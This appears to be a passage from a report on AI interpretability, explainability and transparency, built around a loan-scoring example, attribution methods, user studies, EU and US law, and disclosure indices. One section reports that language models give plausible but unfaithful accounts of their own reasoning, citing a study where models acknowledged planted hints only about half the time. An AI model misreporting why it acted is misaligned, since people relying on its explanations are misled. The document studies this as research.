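The averages are 3 for income and 2 for the clean record. They add up to 5, the gap between her score and the baseline, because Shapley values always sum to that gap.

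Now take a second model with no interaction:

g = 1 + 3a + 2b

For the same applicant and baseline, income contributes 3 and the record 2 in either order. The two explanations are identical, but the models are not, as a pass mark of 4 makes plain:

| Stable income (a) | No past default (b) | Score under f | Score under g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, refused | 1, refused |
| 1 | 0 | 3, refused | 4, approved |
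| 0 | 1 | 2, refused | 3, refused |
| 1 | 1 | 6, approved | 6, approved |

An applicant with a stable income and a past default gets the loan from one model but not the other. The attributions of 3 and 2 fit both mechanisms, so nobody could predict this difference from them. The calculation is correct, but Shapley's method splits the 2 interaction points equally between the two inputs, so nobody can tell from the attributions that those points came from an interaction.

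Sun describes the same weakness in text. In one fact-checking example, the important words include "Rodney", which appears in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for single words cannot show that the output depends on the match between the two mentions. The remedy is to score pairs as well. In the credit example, the report would give 2 for income, 1 for the record and 2 for having both. This would distinguish f from g, but the report would be longer, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 1,225 for a model with 50 inputs.

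The choice of baseline matters just as much. The applicant whom f refuses has a score of 3. If the baseline is someone with neither advantage, her income adds 2 points and her past default contributes nothing, because the baseline person has a default too. If the baseline is an approved applicant with both advantages, her income contributes nothing and her default lowers her score by 3 points. Both calculations are correct, but only the second would help her, because she wants to know why she was refused rather than approved.

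Exact calculation is also impractical for most real models. Fifty inputs have over a million billion combinations, so software samples them or uses shortcuts, and the person reading the explanation gets an estimate.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "you would have been approved if your income had been £3,000 higher". To find one, software searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

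d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where x is the real applicant, t is the pass mark and d measures how far apart the two are. The search can work by submitting altered applications and reading off the scores, so whoever runs it does not need to see inside the model.

Counterfactuals can distinguish the two credit models where the attributions could not. An applicant with neither a clean record nor a stable income would need both to pass under f, but only a stable income to pass under g. However, an applicant with a clean record and no stable income would receive the same explanation from both banks, because she fails under both models and would pass under either with a stable income.

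A true counterfactual can also be useless. Under f, the applicant with a stable income would have been approved if she had never defaulted, but she cannot change her past. Čyras and colleagues distinguish actionable explanations, which show how to get a better outcome, from those that show why a different outcome did not occur. To produce actionable advice, the bank's engineers have to specify which inputs a person can change. They also have to choose d, and so decide whether £1,000 of extra income is a bigger change than closing a credit card. Different choices give different advice, and several changes may be equally close.

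An applicant can follow good advice from a counterfactual explanation and still be rejected. If she takes a better-paid job, her income rises but her time with her current employer falls to zero, which may make the model more likely to reject her. The bank may also have retrained the model by the time she reapplies. A counterfactual describes only what one model would have done with one altered form, but an applicant is likely to take it as a promise about her next application.

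### Reasons written by the model

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will produce fluent reasons. Sun distinguishes explanations in ordinary prose from chain-of-thought reasoning, which the model writes before its answer. Only an explanation written after the answer is strictly post hoc. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the answer, because the model generates each new word from the text so far.

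*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the supporting details in a chatbot's reply are reasons to think the answer is correct, and need not describe how the model arrived at it. Miller calls this kind of account a justification. Suppose a language model marks an applicant down because of her postcode, then writes a paragraph about her debts. The paragraph may be accurate, and her debts may be a good ground for refusal, but they were not why the model marked her down.

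Sun therefore judges explanations by their plausibility (whether people find them coherent and understandable), utility (whether they help people do what they want to do) and faithfulness (whether they match the computation that produced the output). Explanations written by models tend to be plausible, but their fluency doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. In one experiment in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models acknowledged the hints planted in their prompts only 51.4% of the time. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the American law firm Debevoise, calls a model's account of its own output almost certainly inaccurate. That is too strong as a general rule, since a model that acknowledges a hint it used has given a partly accurate account. But readers cannot tell which accounts are accurate just by reading them.

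### Whether explanations help people judge advice

One hope is that explanations will help people notice when a system is wrong. A loan officer who sees that the model relied on an irrelevant detail can overrule it. In early experiments, people who received explanations made better decisions than people working alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would look like an improvement. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

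Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Around 100 people completed each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews and 65% of the 20 logic questions. Workers earned a bonus for each correct decision and more for high overall accuracy, so copying the AI was not the best-paid strategy.

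The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews, chosen by LIME or one of the researchers, and a short written argument for logic questions. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% in the comparison group and 88% with LIME's highlights for the predicted answer.

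The average combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On book reviews, accuracy rose by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who may have learned to distrust the AI after seeing a few. So the main result, that explanations make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is right, depends partly on how easily people can spot the AI's errors.

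Those explanations came mostly from highlighting software and from people, but two later experiments used text from language models. Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each and showed them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were chosen to be too hard for them to check. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.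 Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
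| Answer and summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both experiments an explanation in favour of the answer made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, as in most of the earlier work. The increase was considerably larger for right answers. Taking Theta's right and wrong answers together, people were correct about 44.5% of the time with the answer alone and 47.7% with an explanation. Sources did better, at 52.6%, although people clicked on them in only about 28% of cases. (Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were so popular.)

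In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers at practically the same rate with a reasoning trace as without one. This does not support the paper's conclusion that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness. Arguments for and against look like the most promising format, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

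The study's most troubling result is that participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the argument afterwards and had taken no part in producing the answer.

People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. This protects people only when they can see the contradiction, and a polished explanation leaves none for them to see.

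All these participants were, like the loan officer, deciding whether to follow advice. The applicant already has the bank's decision and wants to check or change it. So an explanation that would do little to improve the officer's accuracy might still show the applicant that the bank has the wrong income on file.

### What the law requires

European lawyers argued for years about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contained a right to an explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues trace the dispute. Some scholars derived the right from the entitlement to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Others denied that it existed, or warned that it could be an illusion because a company might satisfy it with an explanation that nobody could use to challenge the outcome.

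The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the 2025 case of the refused phone contract, that people subject to automated decisions have a right to an explanation. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula alone is not enough. In the terms of Erasmus and colleagues, the court was asking for an interpretation. The court suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

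The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank whose loan officers genuinely make the final decision may fall outside it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in this respect, because it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, which include credit scoring for individuals. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

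The starting date of Article 86 is less clear than it was. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so an applicant probably cannot count on it before 2 December 2027.

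In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Debevoise calls this standard "rationale explainability" and argues that it doesn't require a full account of the model, just as we don't require a full account of a person's thinking. A loan officer cannot say exactly how much her view of the economy or her doubts about an applicant's second job affected her decision, and nobody expects her to. The comparison is fair for a single applicant but weaker for the bank, because a flaw in a model affects every application, while an officer's blind spot affects only the files she handles.

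The American rules do require reasons to be faithful. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so giving a plausible reason that played no part in the decision is unlawful. Lenders that use scoring may choose the reasons in more than one way. They may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These two baselines can yield different reasons for the same refusal. Both methods also assume that each factor earns its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. A model such as f has no separate points for income and past default, so the lender must first decide how to divide the effect of their interaction between them.

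## Transparency: making information about a system available

"Transparent" has two meanings in writing about AI. A model is transparent if someone can understand how it works. An organisation is transparent if it tells outsiders what it has built and how it uses it. The bank could disclose a great deal about a network that nobody understands. It could also replace the network with a five-node decision tree that its engineers understand easily, and tell the applicant and the regulator nothing about it.

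In this report, transparency means disclosing information about a system, partly because "interpretability" already covers understanding how a model works. A lack of disclosure and a lack of interpretability also have different remedies. A government can order a bank to publish its model's error rates by a set date, and the bank can comply, but making a network with billions of parameters understandable takes research that may fail.

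This choice has drawbacks. Much of the technical literature uses the word in the other sense, as Lipton does for his three grades of interpretability. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that the word is also ambiguous between a property of an AI system and a description of what people are in a position to know about it. Calling a company transparent can also suggest more than disclosure provides, since a reader may assume that she could understand the company's system if she looked. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, question this assumption, noting that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

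### What there is to disclose

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three levels at which people can know a computation: which algorithm the system carries out, how the code realises that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. She considers what skilled scientists and programmers can know, and sets aside concealment by companies and information that users cannot understand. Her levels are still useful for listing what to disclose, because the bank would have to provide something different at each.

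At the level of the algorithm, Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that guides learning and one that the system learns. The bank can describe its learning algorithm in a sentence or two. The learned algorithm exists only as 50,601 parameters, which the bank can publish but cannot put into words.

The code includes the programs that turn an application form into numbers, fill in missing answers and compare the score with the cut-off. Someone who knows only the algorithm may not be able to see mistakes in this code. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, implemented the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed, even though the code of both packages was public.

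A record of the run would show which version of the model scored the applicant, what her credit file contained that day and where the cut-off stood. Some faults appear only at this level. Creel gives the example of cosmic rays, which can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data even when the algorithm and the code are sound. Creel also discusses American courts, which have used scores that predict reoffending partly from a person's prior arrests. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the scores will reflect that bias. A defendant could not find it in the algorithm or the code and would need to know how the data was collected.

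Creel argues that each kind of knowledge can exist without the others, and each can also be disclosed without the others. For example, a bank that published its algorithm and code but kept no logs could not tell anyone what had happened to a particular application.

Outsiders also want information about more than a model's computation. Training data matters to writers whose books may be in it and to people whose personal details may be in it. It also matters to anyone reading the model's test scores, because a model that has trained on the test questions will do well on them. Design choices include the model's size, its architecture and what its training rewarded. Access to the weights lets outsiders run the model themselves. Test results are much more useful when the developer also publishes the method, so that others can repeat the test.

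A bank that buys a credit-scoring model could learn from the developer's statement of intended uses that the model was tuned only on mortgage applicants. Incident reports describe failures that occurred after release. The most basic disclosure is that AI is in use. A loan applicant is unlikely to ask how a model scored her if the refusal letter reads as though a loan officer made the decision.

There are good reasons to withhold some information about a system. Details of training data can expose the people in it, and test results that help a buyer judge a model can also help an attacker. If the bank published its model's parameters and cut-off, a fraudster could adjust a false application until it passed. A competitor could also copy the model, though that reason for secrecy matters more to the bank than to the applicant.

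### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

AI developers have borrowed or invented several standard documents for this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the datasheet from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and how to use them. A datasheet for a dataset covers why it was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses it is suited to.

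*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups. The bank's model card might give separate error rates for applicants under 25 and for people with thin credit files, because a single average could hide problems in these groups. A system card is broader, covering the model, the safeguards around it and the results of safety tests. Developers of large language models publish one with a major release, and it can run to well over a hundred pages.

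These documents vary widely between companies. In July 2026 NIST published draft templates meant to make them more uniform, in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). The template for datasets has seven main headings and the one for models has eight. The only compulsory heading in each is the one that identifies the dataset or model, so a public document that named a model precisely and gave no other information would conform to the basic template.

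A stricter default version in the annex makes more of the headings compulsory, including those for a dataset's composition and provenance. It also has an optional heading, "Explainability and Interpretability", for any efforts to make the model produce outputs in a way that people can understand. A developer could therefore complete the compulsory parts without mentioning whether anyone understands the model.

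NIST's draft is voluntary. The agency took comments until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision may be final. It will then go to the standards bodies as a proposal, which they may change.

The templates cover datasets and models but not whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model, which excludes, for example, a separate classifier that screens a chatbot's replies. They left out whole systems because methods for documenting them are less mature, and because they found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, an American advocacy group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from how components interact. It also pointed to several existing research frameworks for documenting systems.

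The loan case supports the objection. The bank's cut-off, its refusal letter and the stranger's unpaid rent in the applicant's file are all outside the model, so a model card could omit them all and still be faultless. Amironesei and Dunietz leave whole systems to future work, which may be reasonable for a standard that needs wide agreement. But until that work is done, a bank could follow the templates closely and disclose little about how it refuses people.

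### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) began a series that scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on. Each edition has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each indicator if it discloses enough about it.

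*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the current set of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. For example, a company earns one point for naming the five largest sources of licensed data, another for disclosing the water used in the final training run, and another for disclosing the five largest government contracts for the model. The researchers send each company its scores and let it reply before they publish.

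| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Developers wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven developers wrote reports; researchers compiled the other six |

The editions are not directly comparable, although their averages appear to show a rise followed by a sharp fall. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers. The 14 that agreed to write reports could add information they had never published, and they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These were real disclosures, even though a questionnaire had prompted them.

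The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, as Stanford University (2025) noted when it announced the fall in the average score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new set also raised the standard for several indicators. The companies assessed also changed, with four scored for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

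Other evidence, which doesn't depend on how the indicators were worded, suggests that companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. In 2025, 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. The decline was also uneven. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and Amazon 2. IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

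Companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power they use, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category that includes a model's size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of these areas and suggest that governments consider intervening.

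The index adds up points, so a figure for water use counts as much as the results of a risk evaluation. The total score therefore measures how much a company discloses, but not whether it discloses what a given reader needs. None of the 100 indicators concerns whether the developer can explain how its model produces an output, so a company could score 100 even if its own engineers had no idea how the model works. The most recent edition is from December 2025.

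### Legal duties to disclose

Several laws now make some disclosures compulsory. They differ in who must disclose and, just as importantly, to whom.

| Law | Who must disclose | Who receives it | What they receive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Organisations that use the system | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
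| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and users of certain systems | People who meet the AI or its output | The fact that AI is involved | Since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, companies building on the model, and the public | Technical documentation and a summary of training content | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public and the state | Safety framework and incident reports | Since January 2026 |
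| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public and the state | Safety framework and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring that someone understand the system. Its current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as the bank. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. The article is one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the later of its two starting dates applies to systems under the Act's Annex I, meaning AI in products that other EU safety laws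 already cover.

On the more natural reading of Article 13, a loan officer can interpret a credit score without knowing how the model produced it, though a lawyer could argue otherwise. For example, the officer can interpret a score of 640 if the provider tells the bank that it goes with a 4% chance of default and that scores are unreliable for thin files. The instructions must cover the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 covers design as well as documentation, so a system whose scores made no sense to any loan officer would break it, even if the provider had honestly documented the problem. The applicant receives nothing under this article and has to rely on the separate duties to explain a decision.

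artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The public does not see this documentation. The Act's Annex XI, which lists what it must contain, includes "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". "Parameters" probably means settings that engineers choose, because the phrase appears among items about design and training choices. Read literally, the phrase would require providers to explain what the numbers inside the model do, which no developer of a large model could do in full. The words "as applicable" also leave room for a short answer.

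The public does receive a summary of the content used to train a model, and neither the summary nor its uses depend on how the model works. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers that collect data online must list the websites from which they took the most. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the summary mainly as a way for copyright holders to judge what types of content a developer used and whether it collected them lawfully. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summary should also help people exercise their data protection rights.

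Article 50 covers the most basic disclosures. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Organisations that use AI must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and some unreviewed text on matters of public interest. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* includes an exception to the interaction duty where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the information must be clear and distinguishable, and must reach people by their first interaction or exposure.

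Article 50 would not help the loan applicant, because the network scores her form without interacting with her. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Like Article 13, it is one of the rules for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed.

The American state laws concern catastrophic risks from the most capable models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, uses "transparency" to mean disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares it with New York's law. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up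 to $1 million for a first violation. A framework describes how the company assesses and limits serious risks. The company can base it entirely on tests of its models' behavior, and can report an incident without knowing what inside the model caused it.

These laws require information about a model, and Article 13 also requires that people can make sense of its outputs. None of them requires anyone to understand how the model's internal parts turn inputs into outputs. A general duty to understand this would effectively ban large neural networks, since nobody could comply. A legislature could limit the duty to high-stakes decisions, where Rudin's argument for inherently interpretable models would support it, but these legislatures have not done so.

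### Open weights and unread reports

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, alter it and study its neurons, as Cammarata did with Qwen3-32B. No model card offers as much detail, and companies often present such a release as the fullest form of openness. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. Leaving it out is a choice, since a Swiss public consortium has released a model's weights, data and training code together.

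A model's weights are a poor substitute for a description of its training data. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book can prompt it to recite passages. If it does, that is good evidence that the book was in the training data, but the book may have been there even if it doesn't, because models do not memorise everything they train on. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on the questions from a well-known test has the same difficulty.

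The index scores support this. The five open-weight developers scored in 2025 averaged higher than the eight others, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. EU law also treats weights and data separately. Under Article 53, as activeMind.legal reproduces it, providers of free and open-source models need not prepare the technical documentation but must still publish the summary of training content. Calling the open-weight model simply "transparent" or "opaque" would therefore be misleading, because its parameters are available but its training data is not.

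A report that contains all the information but is too long for most people to use is a harder case. Suppose the bank publishes a 400-page report on its loan system, with the error rate for thin files on page 312. A regulator's staff could find the figure in a morning, but the applicant would need more than 13 hours to read the report at two minutes a page. It would be odd to say that the bank had withheld the error rate, but it hardly seems right to say that the bank had made it available to her.

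Explainability does not cover this failure, because it concerns the reasons for an output, and the applicant may only want to know how often the system is wrong. Information therefore has to be more than published to count as available. A workable test is whether its intended readers can find and read the part they need, with the time and skill they have. Article 13 sets a similar standard for the instructions given to deployers, which must be concise, accessible and comprehensible. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long or highly detailed documents can overwhelm readers, and suggest separate versions for different audiences, though these take more work to write and keep up to date. The test should not require readers to understand how the model works, because transparency would then include interpretability, and a bank that had disclosed everything it knew could still fail.

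Software may make long disclosures easier to search. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to look for what six companies had disclosed, and the agents helped noticeably. The team still checked every item by hand. An applicant looking for one error rate could do the same check in a minute once an agent had pointed her to the right page.

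## How standards and risk catalogues define the three differently

Companies usually take their definitions of interpretability, explainability and transparency from published standards or lists of risks, which define the terms differently. A bank that reports poor "interpretability" may mean that nobody understands how its model works, or only that its loan officers do not know what the scores mean. Readers need to know whose definitions the bank followed to tell which problem it is reporting.

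### NIST's three questions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of what the system was designed to do. NIST also associates transparency with the question of "what happened" in the system, explainability with "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability with "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

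NIST therefore uses "explainability" for a system's mechanism, which the definitions here assign to interpretability. The terms are only partly reversed, because NIST's "interpretability" covers both the meaning of an output and some of the reasons for it, and those reasons belong to explainability as defined here. Suppose the applicant scores 582 and the bank requires 620. A loan officer who knows that about one in nine borrowers with that score will default has an interpretation in NIST's sense, but still cannot tell the applicant why she received it. However, NIST also suggests addressing poor interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which would include her missed payments.

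The distinction comes from psychology. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) reviewed research on how people make sense of numbers and text. He argues that people form a detailed representation of what they see and, in parallel, a simple "gist", which they rely on to make decisions. If a weather model gives a 6.1342% chance of rain, a beachgoer's gist may be "essentially no chance of rain". He illustrates the difference between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

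The driver can act sensibly without knowing anything about fuel flow, so Broniatowski is right that these are different needs. A refused applicant differs from the driver because she already knows what the output means for her and needs a short, true statement of its cause. Broniatowski thinks explanations, in his sense, generally suit technical practitioners, who use them for debugging. This leaves no obvious place for a true reason that a layperson can use, even though American credit law requires such reasons and he cites that law as one motive for defining the words.

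Five months later NIST published another report, with Broniatowski among its seven authors, that used "explanation" much more broadly. For Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, it is any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. "Process" includes documentation and information about training data, which count as transparency in the sense used here. Their four principles are:

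- The system supplies an explanation.
- The intended recipients understand it.
- It correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- The system operates only under conditions that its design allows for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Other researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the system. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a bank could wrongly refuse a woman's application and still accurately describe how it reached that decision.

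In the 2023 framework, NIST went back to Broniatowski's narrower meaning of interpretability but did not use it consistently. NIST warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. This warning is hard to understand on NIST's own definition, because telling a loan officer what a score means does not make the model less accurate. It makes sense only if interpretability means having a model simple enough to follow. As of July 2026, NIST was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

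### ISO/IEC and the research literature

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly published the technical specification TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for the property that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. The aim is to let companies consult one list of methods even though laws use different words for similar requirements.

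ISO/IEC takes its definition of transparency from ISO/IEC 22989, its 2022 vocabulary of AI terms. A system is transparent if relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about it. This is stricter than NIST's definition because the information must reach stakeholders, not just be available, but looser because the information only has to be "appropriate". According to a note to the definition, disclosing some aspects of a system can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements.

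ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the specification also gives separate names to Mittelstadt's two kinds of "black box". A closed box is a system or model from which other software can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is one that does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. An open-weight language model is opaque but not closed, while a five-node decision tree on the bank's private server is closed to applicants but not opaque. The draft calls the intelligible form "intrinsic interpretability", and a note adds that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify. This is the closest any of these standards comes to interpretability as defined here, but it is narrower because it seems to exclude a model that became understandable only after years of reverse-engineering.

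The same draft separates a rationale, the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. An explanation may express either one. By this definition, a model that lowers an applicant's score because of her postcode but gives her debts as the reason may still have explained its decision, though its explanation would fail the accuracy test set by Phillips and colleagues and break the American credit rules.

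Research papers add further meanings. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who surveyed about 400 contributions to the field, call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, and they use "transparency" as another name for interpretability. They use "explainability" for the details and reasons a model produces to make its functioning clear to a certain audience. None of their definitions concerns disclosure. Mittelstadt places both a model's functionality and its behaviour under interpretability, so the term covers the engineer's question and much of the applicant's.

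| | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions used here | Information about the system is available to those with an interest in it | Someone can give an audience reasons it can understand and use | People can understand how the model's parts turn inputs into outputs |
| NIST's framework | Information is available to people who interact with the system | A representation of the system's mechanisms | What the output means, given the system's purpose |
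| Broniatowski | Not a defined term | An accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output | Putting an output in a context that helps a person decide |
| Phillips and colleagues | Not a defined term | The system supplies reasons that are understandable and accurate | Not a defined term |
| ISO/IEC | Relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | In the draft: the model holds its decision process in an intelligible form |
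| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model is understandable by itself | The model gives details and reasons that make its functioning clear to an audience | The ability to explain or give meaning in terms a human understands |
| Mittelstadt | Information about a system's development and governance | Largely covered by interpretability | How the model functions and how a particular output came about |

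Lawyers who advise companies have had to choose among these meanings. Debevoise limits transparency to telling people that they are dealing with an AI tool or AI-generated content. It defines interpretability much as NIST does, as how understandable, meaningful and helpful an output is for the intended user. Australian practice is closer to the definitions used here. Mallesons' *Risks of gen AI* describes explainability as giving someone an effective mental model of how a system decides, even if they do not fully understand its internal workings. The firm considers this consistent with Australian government guidance. A bank with branches in New York and Sydney could therefore follow official advice in both cities and use "explainability" to mean different things.

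### Where one finding goes

Suppose the engineer reports to the bank's risk department that nobody can say how the network computes the score, and the staff have to record this under a heading. They might take the heading from one of the standards, or from a risk catalogue such as IBM's *AI risk atlas* or the hazard list that Schnitzer and colleagues compiled. *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Challenges* (Saghiri, Vahidipour and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 challenges. The largest collection, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository, sorts more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 subdomains.

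| Document | Heading for "nobody can say how the network computes the score" |
|---|---|
| Definitions used here | Interpretability |
| NIST's framework | Explainability |
| ISO/IEC | Explainability, with the network classed in the draft as an "opaque box" |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Interpretability, also called transparency |
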